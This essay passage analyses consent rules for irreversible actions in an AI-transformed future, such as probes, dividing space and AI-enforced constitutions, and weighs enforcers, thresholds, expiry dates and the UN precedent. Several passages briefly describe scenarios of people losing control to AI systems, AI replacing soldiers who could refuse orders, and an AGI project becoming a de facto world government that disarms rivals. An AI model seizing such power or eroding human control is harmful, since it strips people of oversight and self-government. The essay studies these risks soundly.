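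Goldstein and Salib would rather rely on markets and democracy. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they could not have recognized the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to matter more in the far future, when there will be more ways to go wrong and a long-lived dictator could stay in power longer. Markets can also correct a bad starting point. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel began with enormous advantages, but neither dominates its industry today. Goldstein and Salib would therefore give out property rights in space and let owners trade, even if the first to arrive became the first owners.

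They also warn against seizing power to bring about an excellent future. In their example, a small group with good morals has a 20 percent chance of taking over and producing a future worth 50 percent of the best possible one, while a liberal society is certain to reach 45 percent. If failure yields nothing, the takeover attempt is worth only 10 percent on average, so the liberal society is much better.

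These are good reasons to keep most decisions out of the upper tier. They are weaker for irreversible actions, because voters can replace a government that launched a probe but cannot recall the probe. The American government could break up Standard Oil because it had authority over the company, whereas the first owner of a distant star system might be beyond anyone's reach. Goldstein and Salib argue that lock-in would require uncontested power, which no institution in history has had, and that elections and separated powers help prevent any institution from gaining it. But past institutions depended on human soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, and AI could replace them.

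Goldstein and Salib themselves would not let an ordinary majority decide everything. To stop people from winning elections by creating AI voters, they suggest limiting the share of votes that AI systems can hold or how fast those systems can reproduce, and they say that many of these rules would probably need constitutional protection. So they and supporters of a consent rule disagree partly about how many decisions need such protection.

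### Could a narrower rule avoid these problems?

One reply to Hanson is that a rule can cover a short list of actions instead of all lasting change. It might require wide agreement for launching probes, claiming star systems permanently and setting up AI-enforced constitutions, while leaving cars, cities and ordinary growth alone. Hanson himself distinguishes stopping a few exceptional dangers from stopping all change, which supports this reply. The reply also answers much of the objection from growth, because an economy can become 360 times larger without anyone taking a listed action.

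But a short list would leave out the gradual changes that Hanson describes. People could lose control to AI systems through thousands of small decisions, none of which would require a vote. Economic growth would also make the list harder to enforce. A project that costs 1 percent of the world economy today would cost about 0.003 percent of an economy 360 times larger. Many more actors could then afford it, and the enforcer would have to watch all of them.

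Ord shares some of Hanson's concern about world government. He warns in *The Precipice* that a single point of control could increase the risk of global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. He guesses that it would be better to have only the "bare minimum" of internationally binding constraints needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering humanity's future.

How intrusive this minimum is depends on what it has to prevent. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues targets only superintelligence, yet it would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would search for hidden ones. The treaty might last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they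 think the present course is more dangerous. Ord's minimum would also leave out some decisions that a consent rule might cover, such as how to divide the galaxies, because an unfair division need not threaten anyone's survival.

Another reply is that AI could make the reflection brief. But AI may also speed up the changes that people need to think about, so a shorter reflection helps only if AI speeds up thinking about values even more. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers. At that pace, a 20-year reflection would span as much technological change as 200 years do now, and a rule that blocked change during the reflection would have to block that much.

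Goldstein and Salib consider an extreme case in which a superintelligence does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. Hardly anything else would change in that hour, so their objection from growth would not apply. But they ask what happens if its conclusions differ greatly from what people believe. Forcing society to obey would be illiberal. If it could only argue for its conclusions, it might fail to persuade anyone, and the reflection would have little effect.

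A tiered consent rule would require persuasion, since the AI's conclusions would still need 15 of 20 votes. The process would then take as long as governments need to understand and debate the arguments. But they could agree to postpone probes for ten years without first settling all of ethics, even if each had a different reason.

### Who could be the enforcer?

An enforcer might arise without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. By default, the project's governing board would decide how its AI systems behave. If those systems improved themselves very quickly, the project could gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop rivals from building superintelligence and seize the resources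 of space. Such a project could enforce whichever consent rule it chose, or none at all.

Forethought calls this speculative, and its recommendations apply only to the extent that one takes the scenario seriously. It thinks a company is less likely than a government to end up in this position, because the company's government could take control of it. It would prefer a project run by several democratic countries, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed, weighted share of the votes, so none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population.

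Forethought gives two numerical reasons for limiting the project to democracies. Replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

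These figures help show why a coalition is better than a dictator, but they do not justify letting the coalition decide for billions of outsiders. Even a rule requiring unanimity within the coalition would not protect outsiders, because its members could all approve a division of space that favors themselves. Forethought wants outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Such assurances are hard to believe from a project that can disarm everyone, unless other countries gain some real control over it while they still have bargaining power.

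Countries could also enforce the rule against each other without a central authority. Before any project became dominant, its rivals could threaten war or withhold equipment for making chips. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on its members' own intelligence agencies and, where necessary, economic sanctions. This arrangement would be easier to dismantle than a world army, but countries could also defy it more easily. If the United States or China broke the treaty, the other might be the only country strong enough to respond, and the response could lead to war.

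*The Time of Perils* (2025) is more optimistic about global institutions. It argues from theories of international relations that humanity, if it survives, will probably come under a world system of governance, meaning institutions and norms that settle disputes and reduce competition between great powers. Such a system could be much looser than a world government, and the paper expects it to lower the risk of extinction. However, institutions that settle most disputes might still be unable to stop one determined violator.

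### Is creating the enforcer itself irreversible?

One test of whether an enforcer is reversible is whether its members could abolish it after ten years, even if it resisted. They could abolish a team of inspectors by withdrawing its funding and access, but not a body that controlled the only superintelligence and the only effective army. Creating such a body therefore belongs in the highest tier of the rule it is meant to enforce.

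Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project that would have a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI, prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, and avoid locking in major decisions where possible. These goals are hard to combine because a monopoly makes enforcement easier but also removes the competitors who could check the project if it misused its power.

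Governments would have to vote on creating the enforcer before anyone could enforce the result, and while they could still stop the project that might otherwise take over the role. Requiring 15 of 20 votes would also let six governments block the creation of any enforcer. If a single actor later caused a catastrophe that an enforcer would have stopped, their refusal would have been as irreversible as creating a tyrant.

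Governments could reduce both dangers by starting with inspections and sanctions and requiring a new vote before giving the enforcer more power. They could also have a body other than the inspectors decide whether to use force. This would not work if the technology advanced so fast that only a very powerful enforcer could keep up.

### How could the rule end?

Hanson's worry is strongest when the rule needs as much agreement to end as to use. The alternatives below assume 20 members and a threshold of 15 for irreversible actions:

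| How the rule ends | Members needed to keep it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| When 15 vote to end it | 6 | A small group can preserve it forever |
| When 11 vote to end it | 10 | A bare majority can get around the threshold of 15 |
| After 20 years, unless 11 vote to renew it | 11 | Actors can prepare and wait |
| After 20 years, unless 15 vote to renew it | 15 | Six members can end a rule that still works |
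| When enough vote to end it, from 18 at first down to 11 after 70 years | 3 at first, 10 later | Actors can wait for the threshold to fall |

Intelsat, the international satellite organization that governments set up in 1964 under an interim agreement, is a partial precedent for expiry dates. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* records that the agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969. The permanent agreements came into force in 1973. Forethought uses Intelsat as a model for an AGI project whose members would have to renegotiate its governance after a fixed number of years, when AI could help them design something better.

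The United Nations shows how a planned review can fail. According to the Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion*, many founding members saw the Security Council veto as a temporary measure to test for ten years. Article 109 of the UN Charter put a review conference on the agenda for 1955 if none had taken place by then. Calling it required only a majority of the General Assembly and the votes of any seven Security Council members. Both bodies agreed to hold it at an "appropriate time". As Bellion-Jourdan recounts, a committee kept concluding that the time had not come. The committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s, and the conference has still not taken place.

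The low threshold for holding a review did not help much, because the charter stayed in force without one and any change still needed the consent of every permanent member. WFM-IGP's *Reviving Article 109* points out that the permanent members cannot veto the calling of a conference. But any one of them can block the result by refusing to ratify it, even if the other 192 member states support it. A review date is therefore much weaker than an expiry date, which ends the rule unless its supporters win a vote.

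An expiry date, though, encourages actors to wait. A government could design its probes, build the launchers and be ready on the day the rule ended. If it valued a gain 5 percent less for each year of delay, a 20-year wait would reduce the value of launching by almost two thirds. For a ruler who expected to live for millennia and discounted the future by only 0.1 percent a year, the same wait would reduce it by about 2 percent. So expiry dates do least to discourage patient actors, who may be the most interested in permanent power. As the date approached, even governments that preferred to keep waiting might prepare to launch for fear that someone else would go first.

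Letting 11 members end the rule prevents a small minority from preserving it, but it creates a loophole. Eleven governments that could not win 15 votes for their probes could abolish the rule and then launch them. One remedy is to require two votes, several years apart, with at least 11 members in favor each time. Suppose each member has a 70 percent chance of voting to end the rule when it should end, and a 30 percent chance when it should not. If the two votes are independent, the group ends the rule 91 percent of the time when it should and 0.03 percent of the time when it should not. A single vote with a threshold of 15 would end it 42 percent of the time when it should and 0.004 percent of the time when it should not. The second vote adds little without new evidence, so the time between the votes should be long enough for members to learn something or for new governments to take office.

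The threshold could also fall over time. In the last design in the table, 18 members must agree to end the rule during the first decade, and the number falls by one every ten years until it reaches 11. Three members can keep the rule at first, but after 70 years it takes ten. This resembles Strulovici's solution for policy trials, in which continuing requires more support as time passes. However, 14 governments with a harmful plan could wait 40 years, end the rule and carry out the plan without persuading anyone else. The group could lower the threshold only after certain safety tests succeeded, but somebody would have to judge the tests, and those who wanted to keep the rule could dispute every result.

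People sometimes find other ways to change an institution when its formal rules make change nearly impossible. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the United Nations has changed through new interpretations of its charter, which do not depend on the permanent members' consent the way amendments do. Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal for states to found a successor organization if a permanent member blocks widely supported reforms, much as the American founders replaced their confederation. Both methods could free a group from a consent rule it no longer needed, but a majority could also use them to evade a rule that was still needed. Both work only while members can disobey or leave, and an enforcer with the only effective army could prevent them from doing either.
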